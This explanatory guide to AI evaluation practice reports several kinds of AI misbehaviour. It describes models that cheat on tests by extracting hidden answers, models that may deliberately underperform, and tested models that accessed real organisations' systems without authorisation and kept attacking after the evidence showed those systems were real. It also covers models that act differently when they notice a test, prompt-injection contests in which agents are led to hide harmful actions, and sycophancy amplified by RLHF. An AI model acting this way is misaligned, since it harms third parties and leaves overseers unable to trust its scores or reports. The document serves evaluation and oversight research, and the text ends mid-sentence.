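Labels cost money, so a team testing several models may want to label one model's outputs and apply the same correction to the rest. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* describes a method that seems to allow this. That 2025 paper uses the grader's sensitivity $q_1$ and specificity $q_0$ to correct the raw pass rate $\hat p$. The formula is

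$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

In the example, it also gives 76%, but with a standard error of about 2.0 points, slightly larger than with the nurses' labels alone. Its advantage is that the two error rates describe the grader, so they might hold for any model it grades.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a case in which correcting AI graders' verdicts made a comparison between two models less accurate. On a set of biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts from two AI graders put Gemma 12 or 13 points behind. With the same correction applied to both models, one grader put Gemma 33 points behind and the other put it 22 points behind, and both confidence intervals excluded zero.

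The graders were much worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones for Gemma than for Qwen. Fiedler measures this with Youden's $J$, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. $J$ is 0 for a grader that guesses and 1 for a perfect grader. For the two graders, $J$ was 0.09 and 0.18 on Gemma's answers but 0.38 and 0.53 on Qwen's. The correction divides by $J$, so a low value magnifies any mismatch. PPI++ with separate labels for each model got the direction of the lead right but estimated its size at 13 to 15 points. With a grader this poor, a team should make a weaker claim or have people do the grading.

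When the model or the task changes, the team needs new human labels on the new outputs. If only the grader changes, the team can keep its human labels and run the new grader on the same outputs, provided it has not tuned the new grader on them. It should also record the grader's exact version and prompt, because a provider may update a model without changing its name.

### Flagging individual verdicts

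PPI corrects an average, but it can't show which verdicts are wrong. In the example, about one in ten passes is a mistake, which matters if the service plans to send passed replies to patients. Several methods are designed to flag doubtful verdicts for a person to review.

One of these, SCUR, uses a panel of AI graders and needs no human labels. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, give a verdict a higher risk score when the panel as a whole is unsure, when a grader's confidence doesn't fit what the other graders' answers would predict, or when preferences shift after a change that shouldn't matter, such as swapping the answers. They tested it on five benchmarks, where the panels' majority verdicts were wrong 27% of the time on average. If a team accepted the half of verdicts with the lowest risk scores unread, 14.7% of them would still be wrong, compared with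 17.4% for the best simpler method.

SCUR can catch some errors that a count of votes would miss. In one comparison, all the graders chose the wrong answer, but SCUR flagged the verdict because it was unstable when the answers swapped places. Mukherjee and Sitaram instead train a small classifier on human labels to flag likely errors from a grader's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a verdict. On the benchmark where the graders were right 45.6% of the time, the classifier was right 84.6% of the time, or 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features. This method requires access to the grader's internals, which most commercial providers don't give.

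Any method that looks for disagreement or instability can miss an error that the graders share. If every grader on a panel learned the same outdated drug dose, they will all pass a reply that repeats it, with high confidence, in either order and under a stricter rubric. The risk score will then be low, and no person will see the reply. Shared errors seem common, since Lukassen and colleagues found that the same prompts cause errors in both typed decision models and ordinary language models. Ba and colleagues themselves warn that a low score is no guarantee when graders share errors.

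The team therefore needs people to check a random sample of the unflagged verdicts, using information the graders don't have, such as current prescribing guidance or what later happened to the patient. It should keep these labels separate from those on flagged replies when it calculates a corrected pass rate. The grader makes more mistakes than usual on flagged replies, so treating them as a random sample would make it look worse than it is.

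## Planning and scoring a red-teaming exercise

An AI grader can score only the replies it receives, so it won't catch a failure that no test message provokes. Red-teamers look for messages that provoke such failures. They tend to find failures that other tests miss, but their results are a poor measure of how common those failures are.

### From a named harm to a retest

Suppose the health service worries that its model might reveal one patient's details to another person. The team first writes down the harm and who might cause it, such as a former partner who knows the patient's name and date of birth, has an ordinary account and can spend an evening trying. Security specialists call this description a threat model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) say in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that it should include a precise criterion for success, the range of goals an attacker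 might have, and the conditions the attacker works under. The health service could count any reply that contains a true fact from someone else's record. An invented address would not count, though the testers should still note it.

The team then chooses testers and decides what to give them. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) lists questions to settle before, during and after an exercise, including whether the testers' resources match the adversary's. Testers who have a copy of the model without safeguards may find more faults, but their results won't show what the former partner could do. The team also sets the scope by deciding which version of the model and its software to test and which harms to leave out. If the model can take actions, the team also decides how to keep it away from real systems, which some tests have reached by mistake.

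A stopping rule might be 300 attempts, or three hours per tester. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that exercises end as soon as harmful content appears. One successful attempt shows that the system can fail, but stopping there biases the measured success rate upward. If every attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and many teams each stop at their first success, the rates they calculate will average about 4.7%.

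Testers should record every attempt, including the failures, with the full exchange, the model's version and settings, and the tester's identity. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because existing logs were not detailed enough to reanalyse. People who made none of the attempts should score them, since a tester who earns money or credit for a success has a reason to count doubtful attempts as successes.

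An engineer reruns each successful attack several times, because a model can answer the same message differently. The engineer can then report, for example, that a leak recurred in six of ten reruns. Leaks that recur only once in fifty reruns still count.

Developers might fix the fault with further training, add a filter, or remove the model's access to records it doesn't need. The plan has to leave time for these changes before launch. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) notes that red teaming in companies competes for time with the release schedule.

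The retest should include the attempts that worked before, new attempts by testers who know about the repair, and ordinary requests. The ordinary requests check whether the repair has made the model refuse too much. Feffer and colleagues mention models that would not explain how to buy a can of Coke. The repair has created a new fault if the health service's model stops telling patients about their own appointments.

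### Choosing the testers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early large exercise, run at Anthropic between November 2021 and June 2022. In it, 324 crowd workers in the United States made 38,961 attempts to get AI assistants to say something harmful. About 50 of the workers made 80% of the attempts. Most workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, and some saved time by reusing one template. None of the workers tried to obtain harmful code, although the models had learned some programming, and Anthropic's staff found successful kinds of attack that were absent from the crowd's data.

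Other kinds of testers have different blind spots.

| Testers | Tend to find | Tend to miss | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain experts | Dangers and errors that only a specialist recognises | Problems outside their speciality | Fees, and often months of work |
| General testers | Offensive or plainly bad replies | Harms that take expertise or long effort to produce | Wages, and sorting many similar attempts |
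| Open competition | Unusual failures, often thanks to a few very skilled people | Anything the organisers did not set as a task | Prizes, building the scenarios, running the models |
| Automated search | Many variations on known failures | Harms unlike its examples, and cultural meanings | Computing, and people to write examples and check results |

In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, crowd workers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task and mostly stayed with harms that were easy to produce. Two reports described work that lasted six or seven months before release. Developers usually published what they paid crowd workers but not what they paid experts, so it's hard to compare value for money. Competitions can be cheap per attempt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one with a prize pool of $40,000,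 or about 15 cents per attempt before the organisers' own costs.

Automated search still depends on people. A practitioner interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) said that human experts must supply the first cases and principles in a field that has none. *Bridging the Scale Gap* (2026) says that automated methods can miss culturally dependent harms from image generators. Its hybrid method uses software to expand prompts that people wrote.

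Scale AI reports that it finds new vulnerabilities more efficiently by combining automated tests, general testers and experts, but it is a vendor evaluating its own approach. Feffer and colleagues, who are academics, also think a mixed team could help, based on earlier crowdsourcing research. The health service could use software to generate variations of known failures, ask patients to look for problems that staff wouldn't think of, and save its doctors for replies that only a doctor can judge.

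### Deciding whether an attempt succeeded

Ganguli and colleagues deliberately left "harmful" undefined and let testers rate their own success from 0 to 4. Three other people then rated a sample of 1,000 attempts. Agreement among all four raters, measured with a version of kappa for more than two people, was only 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no, and to 0.55 when they also left out the tester's own rating.

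Many later studies have borrowed a definition of harm or given none. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that five had developed their own definition of harm and 23 had none. It also applied eight automatic scorers to the same 1,040 replies from two older Llama models. The success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the scorer and the model. The first model looked more vulnerable with one scorer (4.4% against 1.9%) and less vulnerable with another (3.5% against 7.7%), while human labels showed little difference (4.2% against 5.0%).

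Some of the scorers disagreed about what counts as harm. One model, asked for fake news, wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two scorers flagged it for violence, and two others treated it as a parody. Other disagreements were mistakes, such as when a scorer flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. One researcher wrote all the human labels, using a written criterion. The labels are a useful reference, but other people might have judged some responses differently.

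Wan and colleagues suggest that a team decide how much weight to give to whether the model did what the request asked and whether the output could cause harm. A usable guide to a crime does what was asked and could cause harm, while an obviously silly news story may only do what was asked. The requests also need checking. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten requests that an earlier study had used to test whether models broke OpenAI's policy on political activities, and found only one that a model would clearly break the policy by answering.

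Even a fairly accurate scorer can mislead when successes are rare. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, $s$ the share of real successes that the scorer catches and $f$ the share of failed attempts that it wrongly counts, the expected measured rate is

$$s\alpha + f(1-\alpha).$$

With $\alpha = 1\%$, $s = 90\%$ and $f = 3\%$, the measured rate is about 3.9%, and more than three-quarters of the recorded successes are false alarms. People should therefore read every recorded success, plus a random sample of the other attempts to find missed successes. As with any AI grader, they should also check the scorer separately on each model. Even if it is equally accurate on both models, their measured rates may not be comparable. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, a scorer that is right 80% of the time on each of two equally vulnerable systems gives them measured success rates of 60% and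 46%.

### Success per attempt, per scenario and per tester

The competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe shows how much a success rate depends on what the organisers count. Its 464 participants tried to make AI agents, which are models that use tools to take actions, do something harmful on behalf of an outsider. Each scenario gave the agent an ordinary job such as checking email and let the participant control one item the agent would read. In most scenarios, the participant succeeded only if a program confirmed the harmful action and a language model judged that the agent's final reply concealed it. The organisers hid the names of the 13 models so that reputation wouldn't affect which ones participants attacked. Several companies with models in the competition also helped sponsor it and write the paper.

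After the organisers removed duplicates, 8,648 of the 271,588 attempts had succeeded, or 3.2%. But participants saw the agent's reply before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging, and they submitted only 67,634, of which 12.8% succeeded. The 3.2% figure counts the unsubmitted attempts as failures, although nobody judged them.

Attackers' success rate was much higher per scenario than per attempt. Claude Opus 4.5 failed in only 0.5% of attempts, but participants broke it at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results (35%). Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 8.5% of attempts and at least once in every scenario. Either measure would help someone choose between these 2025 models, since both favour Claude. The 35% is more useful for deciding whether Claude was safe to connect to a payroll system, and a list of the 13 scenarios would be more useful still.

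An attacker who gets more attempts is more likely to succeed in a given scenario. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a competition in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of the targeted behaviours after one query, and the figure rose to nearly 100% for most models after ten.

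The success rates of two attack methods can't be compared fairly when the number of attempts differs. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a paper that reported an 89% success rate for its new method and 31% for an older one. The new method had 392 replies per request in which to succeed, while the older one had a single reply. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 unaltered requests to one model up to 50 times each, and 83% succeeded at least once. The best of 17 published methods had scored 88% on the same model with about 50 tries and a slightly different scorer.

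The share of testers who succeed shows how much skill it takes to make a system fail. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports on a ten-day contest with 217 active participants, of whom about 98% solved the introductory task and about 34% solved the last one. People who enter a security contest are probably better at this than most of the public, so the health service couldn't assume that a third of its patients would manage the last task.

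### What 300 attempts without a failure show

Suppose the health service's testers make 300 attempts and none succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance $p$ of success, the chance of seeing no successes is $(1-p)^{300}$. This falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01.$$

The true success rate could therefore be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. For $n$ attempts, this upper bound is roughly $3/n$.

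A 1% chance may sound small, but an attacker can keep trying. The chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63.$$

Neither calculation gives the failure rate in ordinary use. The testers were trying to cause leaks and most patients aren't, so the ordinary rate could be far below 1%. But patients also write things that no tester thought of, and some of those might cause leaks much more often. To estimate the ordinary rate, the service needs a random sample of real messages, like the one it used to test for missed urgent cases.

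The assumptions behind the calculations are also shaky. If ten testers make 30 attempts each, and the correlation between attempts by the same tester is 0.05, the 300 attempts give about as much information as 122 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to about 2.4%. If no attempt succeeds, the team can't estimate that correlation from its own data.

The 63% figure depends on every attempt having the same chance of success. Suppose instead that attacks always succeed in one scenario out of 100 and never in the rest. The average success rate is still 1%, but 100 attempts at a single randomly chosen scenario have only a 1% chance of producing any success, while one attempt at each scenario is certain to produce exactly one. Real attackers also learn from their failures and copy one another. In Dziemian's competition, successes against several models rose sharply at certain points, perhaps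 because participants had found an attack that worked and reused it.

Dziemian and colleagues warn that their attack success rates don't measure security in real use. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to cause, and real attackers seldom have this information. The researchers therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for a single exchange. That bound seems too low, because the rates average over beginners and experts, and a skilled attacker with the same information would presumably do better than average.

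A retest has similar limits. When the organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks, many failed even against the model they had originally worked on. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, but none of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5. Passing a retest with attacks collected from a weak model is therefore little evidence that a strong model is secure.

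### Does red teaming only reassure?

Feffer and colleagues studied six red-teaming exercises and 104 research papers and found no agreement on what red teaming is for, who should do it or what to report. Only half of the exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour. None led a developer to withhold its model, and it was often unclear whether the developer had fixed the problems testers found. They conclude that presenting red teaming as the answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safer without protecting them much. They also point to a conflict of interest. A company's own team may never recommend blocking a release, and outsiders who would recommend it usually lack the power to block one.

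One reply is that much red teaming was never meant to measure anything. Chouldechova and colleagues strongly criticise success rates but accept that red teaming can be an "existence proof", showing that a failure can happen without estimating how often. Feffer and colleagues concede that all six exercises revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed.

This argument defends the failures that testers find well, but it doesn't support a developer's claim that testers found nothing serious. Readers can't judge that claim unless they know who tested the model, what they looked for, how long they spent and what access they had. An existence proof also can't settle whether to release a model when every model fails somewhere, as all 13 did in Dziemian's competition. The health service should decide before testing which failures would delay its launch and who has the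 authority to delay it. For some harms, it would also want to know what an attacker could do without the model, which requires an uplift trial.

Some narrower standards have appeared since 2024. STREAM covers how to report chemical and biological tests, and NIST's draft guidance of January 2026 covers automated benchmarks. Researchers have also built shared scorers to make results comparable, but HarmBench's scorer missed 21 of the 48 successes that Wan and colleagues labelled. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) still described a lack of consensus on scope, structure and criteria, though it cited earlier research for this.

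A standard for reporting looks more achievable than a standard definition of harm. Drawing on interviews with 22 practitioners, *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) argues that people construct "harmfulness" through their choice of prompts, categories and metrics. A hospital and a games company will reasonably choose differently. Even if they withhold the text of dangerous attacks, both could still publish their threat model, their testers' expertise and access, the number of attempts per scenario, the scoring rule with its error rates, and the risks they knowingly left untested.

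### Protecting the testers

Red-teamers may spend hours producing and reading descriptions of violence or abuse. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) collects reports of guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Content moderators mostly review similar material that others have made, whereas a red-teamer may have to play an abuser or a racist and help create it. Pendse and colleagues think this active role adds to the harm. They cite an experiment in which people gave pretend electric shocks to a virtual woman and showed physical signs of stress, although they knew she wasn't real. The effect was weaker but still present when she communicated only by text.

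That experiment measured stress at the time, not lasting harm, and the reports from red-teamers don't show how many are affected. Ganguli and colleagues found that their testers generally enjoyed the work, and reviewers who answered a voluntary survey reported few negative emotions. But those testers chose their own topics and could stop whenever they liked, and an employee who tests for child abuse material every day has much less choice.

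Anthropic warned its workers about the content beforehand and encouraged them to avoid topics they couldn't tolerate. Reviewers could preview a conversation and skip it, and they could talk to one another and to the researchers in a shared chat channel. Such contact may matter more where confidentiality agreements prevent testers from discussing their work with friends. *PersonaTeaming* raises the possibility that writing about a character in the third person, instead of speaking as that character, could give testers some psychological distance.

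Pendse and colleagues argue that employers have a duty to protect red-teamers, as they do with other workplace hazards. They look for models in professions that share parts of the job. Actors play malicious people, therapists have to work through their own part in possible harm, and conflict photographers document terrible things. These are sensible places to look, but a practice that helps actors may not help red-teamers, so employers should check on red-teamers' wellbeing over time.

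A workshop at CHI 2026, a conference on human-computer interaction, addressed the conflict between testing more and protecting the testers. In *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation*, Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues (2026) set out two strands of work: agreeing on goals and principles for effective and humane red teaming, and identifying useful tools, such as libraries of scenarios, written roles for testers, and ways of calibrating automated tests against human expertise. Automation could spare people a lot of repetitive work, but it could also make the remaining work more distressing, because someone who checks only the outputs software has flagged will see a higher proportion of disturbing ones. Employers may therefore need to limit the hours people spend on checking, even if the total amount of human testing falls.

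## Checking that the model and the test environment behave as assumed

A score from red teaming or any other test supports a claim about a model only if the model tried to do the task, did not exploit the scoring, could not affect anything outside the test, and acted as it would in real use. The score can't show whether these assumptions held. A model that solves 60% of the tasks gets the same score as one that finds the answers to 60% of them in a file. Reviewers therefore have to read transcripts, which record what the model wrote and did at each step, and logs from the machines it used.

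### Low scores and deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test. A model might sandbag a test of dangerous knowledge, for example, if a high score would lead its developer to restrict or retrain it. But a broken tool, a short time limit or a refusal also produces a low score, so a reviewer should start by reading the failed runs and sorting them by cause.

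A test score can be suspicious because it is too low. A model that guesses on 100 questions with four options each will get about 25 right, and has about a 1 in 7,000 chance of getting 10 or fewer. A score that low suggests that the model recognised the right answers and avoided them, unless the scoring program has mixed up the options. A model that aimed for an unremarkable score would pass this check.

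Trying to raise the score is more informative. Testers call this capability elicitation, and it can involve better prompts, more attempts, extra tools or a little training on similar tasks. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, includes elicitation experiments in its guidance for outside evaluators. If brief training raises the score a lot, even on tasks unlike those in the training, the model probably already had the ability. If the score doesn't jump, that is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because the testers may not have found what works. They may also not have tried hard, since a developer that wants to release a model benefits from a low score on a test of dangerous abilities. A report should therefore describe how much elicitation the testers tried.

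### Scores that models get by cheating

Models can also score too high by cheating. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of tasks it completes half the time. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same harness, and the estimated time horizon depended on how METR treated those attempts.

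| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each way of scoring cheating implies a different assumption about how the model would have done without the exploit. Suppose a model makes 40 attempts, solving 20 honestly, failing 10 and cheating on 10. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 75% if it counts as success and 67% if the testers discard those attempts. The 50% figure is right only if the model could not have solved any of the ten honestly, and the 75% figure only if it could have solved them all. The 67% figure is right only if it would have done as well on those ten as on the rest, which is unlikely if it cheats mostly on tasks it finds hard.

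METR considers none of its three figures robust. The highest is far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, so the interval stretches to more than five years of full-time work. The 11.3-hour figure depends on METR having caught the cheating, because any exploit it missed counts as an honest success. METR still concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones, but it based this on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores from OpenAI.

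To check for cheating, a reviewer should read the successful runs as well as the failures, especially quick successes on hard tasks, and look for any contact with the answers or the scoring program. Testers should publish the score under each way of treating the runs that cheated. They can then remove the loophole, state the rule plainly and run the task again. METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat.

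METR found it reassuring that the cheating was so open. It reasoned that if OpenAI catches and reports this cheating, OpenAI would probably also catch worse tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. That may be too optimistic, since a model with worse aims would have more reason to hide them. METR would worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. Testers can partly check whether cheating is going undetected by planting known examples among the transcripts and counting how many their detector finds.

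### Tests that reached real organisations

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped an isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have had internet access (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In six of these runs, models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

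The prompts described these models' environment as a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the machines and the connection was open. The models had therefore not broken out of anything, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the tests, knew about the error. Two of the organisations had not noticed the intrusion before Anthropic told them, and Anthropic had not yet managed to reach the third.

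Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a reviewer who read 500 random transcripts would have had about a 2% chance of seeing one. Finding events this rare requires searching for signs of outside contact, but a search can miss whole batches of records. In September, Anthropic reported that its first scan had missed a set of transcripts from machines with internet access. It had found them in August while gathering material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January.

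Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first filter flagged 9.2 million of them for signs such as public web addresses, and Claude read those. The scan found the four known incidents and nothing else as severe. But a search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic already knew about these four when it designed the scan.

According to a commentary in SC Media, OpenAI disclosed a similar case in a test run with Irregular, and Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to the same underlying issue. If separate companies all test in one supplier's environment, their results are less independent than they seem. METR (2026) reported at the end of August that an initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

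A statement in a prompt or contract that a test has no internet access is not evidence of isolation. A reviewer should ask whether anyone tried to reach the internet from the test machines before the run, and what happened. Anthropic accepts that careful checks of every connection and live monitoring of the logs would have helped expose the fault sooner. Live monitoring is also necessary because a model may break through isolation that worked at the start, as the Hugging Face case showed.

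The reviewer should also check that invented company names don't belong to real companies, as one did here, and that each task can be solved within its limits. In two of the incidents, the model failed to reach its intended target and then looked elsewhere. A task that can't be solved within its limits can't measure ability, because even a perfect model that kept to the rules would fail.

### What a model says about being tested

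Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems for covert misbehaviour, defines evaluation awareness as the ability to tell testing from real use and to adapt to the difference, for instance by behaving more safely when tested. Researchers can fairly easily count how often a model's written reasoning mentions a test. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the rate of such mentions rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. In 2026, METR observed substantial reasoning about the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol.

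A tenfold rise in remarks about being tested doesn't imply a tenfold rise in changed behaviour. A model may notice a test without mentioning it, or mention it and behave no differently. Comparing runs with and without such remarks doesn't establish whether noticing the test changed the behaviour, because an artificial-looking task may both prompt the remark and make it easy to behave well.

The incidents at Anthropic show that a model's own account can be misleading. While attacking real systems, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and in July Anthropic concluded that the model had believed this. In September, Anthropic said that it should not have made such strong claims from the model's statements alone. By then it had rerun the model from points in the original transcript with the evidence edited. When the signs that the systems were real became clearer, the model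 acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the earlier steps, were much more likely to recognise it as real.

Mythos 5 behaved similarly in a July test by the UK AI Security Institute, trying to attack a real software project. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that it carried on even when told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. When Anthropic replayed the run from one point, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%.

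Anthropic's results for its newer models are harder to interpret. In a simulated copy of the earlier incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, but only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The test therefore can't show what these two models would do if they thought the systems were real.

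To find out whether awareness of being tested changes the model's behaviour, testers have to vary the signs of a test and keep everything else the same. The health service could give the model the same messages twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once exactly as live messages arrive, and compare how often it refers patients. It could also run the model alongside the nurses for a month without sending its replies. If the model refers more patients when the messages look like a test, its test score overstates how well it handles urgent cases in live use. Finding no difference is reassuring only to the extent that the live-looking version was convincing.

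### Records that a test should keep

A model's account of its situation can mislead an automated reviewer too. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads models' reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the claim that the environment was simulated. Testers therefore need records that don't depend on what the model wrote, such as network logs. They also need to be able to work out which runs a fault affected when it is discovered months later. The SC Media commentary proposes a dated record of every run, and most of the items below come from that commentary.

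| Record | What it lets a reviewer establish |
|---|---|
| Versions of the harness and environment | Whether a fault discovered later affected the run |
| Network access that the machines actually had | Whether the model could reach anything outside |
| List of systems the model was allowed to act on | Whether it went beyond them |
| Model version, settings and active safeguards | Which system the score describes |
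| Full transcript and network log | Whether the model cheated or left the test |
| Scoring rule and any scores changed by hand | What the result would be under another rule |

The commentary also calls for contracts that require suppliers to tell customers about any serious fault in an environment they used, even if it was found in someone else's test. Customers could then ask which of their past runs were affected. This would help smaller buyers, such as the health service, that can't search millions of transcripts themselves. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that test sets, thresholds and grading rules should also be open to audit, because companies use the results to decide whether to release or withdraw a system. Testers should keep all these records for as long as anyone relies on the score. Anthropic found the January incident in August, and would have missed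 it if the transcripts had been deleted after six months.

### What outside evaluators need

A developer can make all these checks itself, but it then decides what to look for and what to publish. Outside evaluators can correct for this if they have enough access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model. Apollo has since become an embedded evaluator and so has an interest in the argument, but METR similarly thinks that a test before release can't show whether a model has learned to evade monitoring.

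Evaluators also need time to follow up on what they find. Anthropic's agreement with METR to investigate the four incidents runs for eight weeks, and they can extend it.

An evaluator's right to publish matters as much as its access. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

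Readers also need evidence that they can check. Anthropic has published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, so other researchers can test Anthropic's interpretation. When evidence has to stay secret, an evaluator can at least state whether it affects the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, apart from the exceptions it notes, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

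Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it. This standard is hard to meet because an evaluator nearly always depends on the developer for access. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that this dependence makes evaluators subordinates, who cooperate well with companies until a result calls for something the companies won't like.

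### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company and give them access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Later that month, both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes independent auditors or evaluators.

Critics objected that the companies would choose their own examiners. The first examiner Anthropic named was Accenture, a consultancy that it pays for the work and with which it already runs a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom said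 they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*.

Anthropic has since gone further than OpenAI. By 15 October it had given six METR employees office space, company equipment and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material. Its other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing part of an Anthropic risk report, needs approval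 to publish.

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that they may speak only to employees OpenAI authorises, and that OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable. The nonprofit Transluce set out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception, and will take no payment beyond computing costs and facilities. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can redact non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a committee of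 the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge. Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's, which supports his argument. The ban on results about internal models is a serious limit, because some of the worst risks may arise before release. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

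Better access won't make the tests themselves more reliable. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this point in its title, and Anthropic's experience supports it. The company's checks before release did not reveal that Mythos 5 would behave as it did, and it describes building tests that represent a model's behaviour in real use as an open research problem. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had signs of both simulation and reality and could not be solved within the rules, and an embedded evaluator would also have had to think of trying one.

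## Finding out whether human approval still tracks correctness

Even when a model performs as well as it can and the test environment is sound, people may approve wrong answers. These false approvals are especially damaging in RLHF, because training on human approval also rewards the errors that people tend to miss.

Suppose 60% of a model's answers are correct both before and after training, and judges always approve 90% of the correct ones. Before training they approve 30% of the wrong answers, and afterwards 60%. Total approval is then

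$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 66\% \text{ before}, \qquad 0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.6 = 78\% \text{ after}.$$

Approval has risen by 12 points although the model is no better, and the share of approved answers that are wrong has gone from 18% to 31%. Approval would have risen even if the model had got worse. If only 50% of answers were correct after training, approval would still be 75%.

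Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training pushes a model this way. In an idealised version of RLHF, the probability of giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$ changes as

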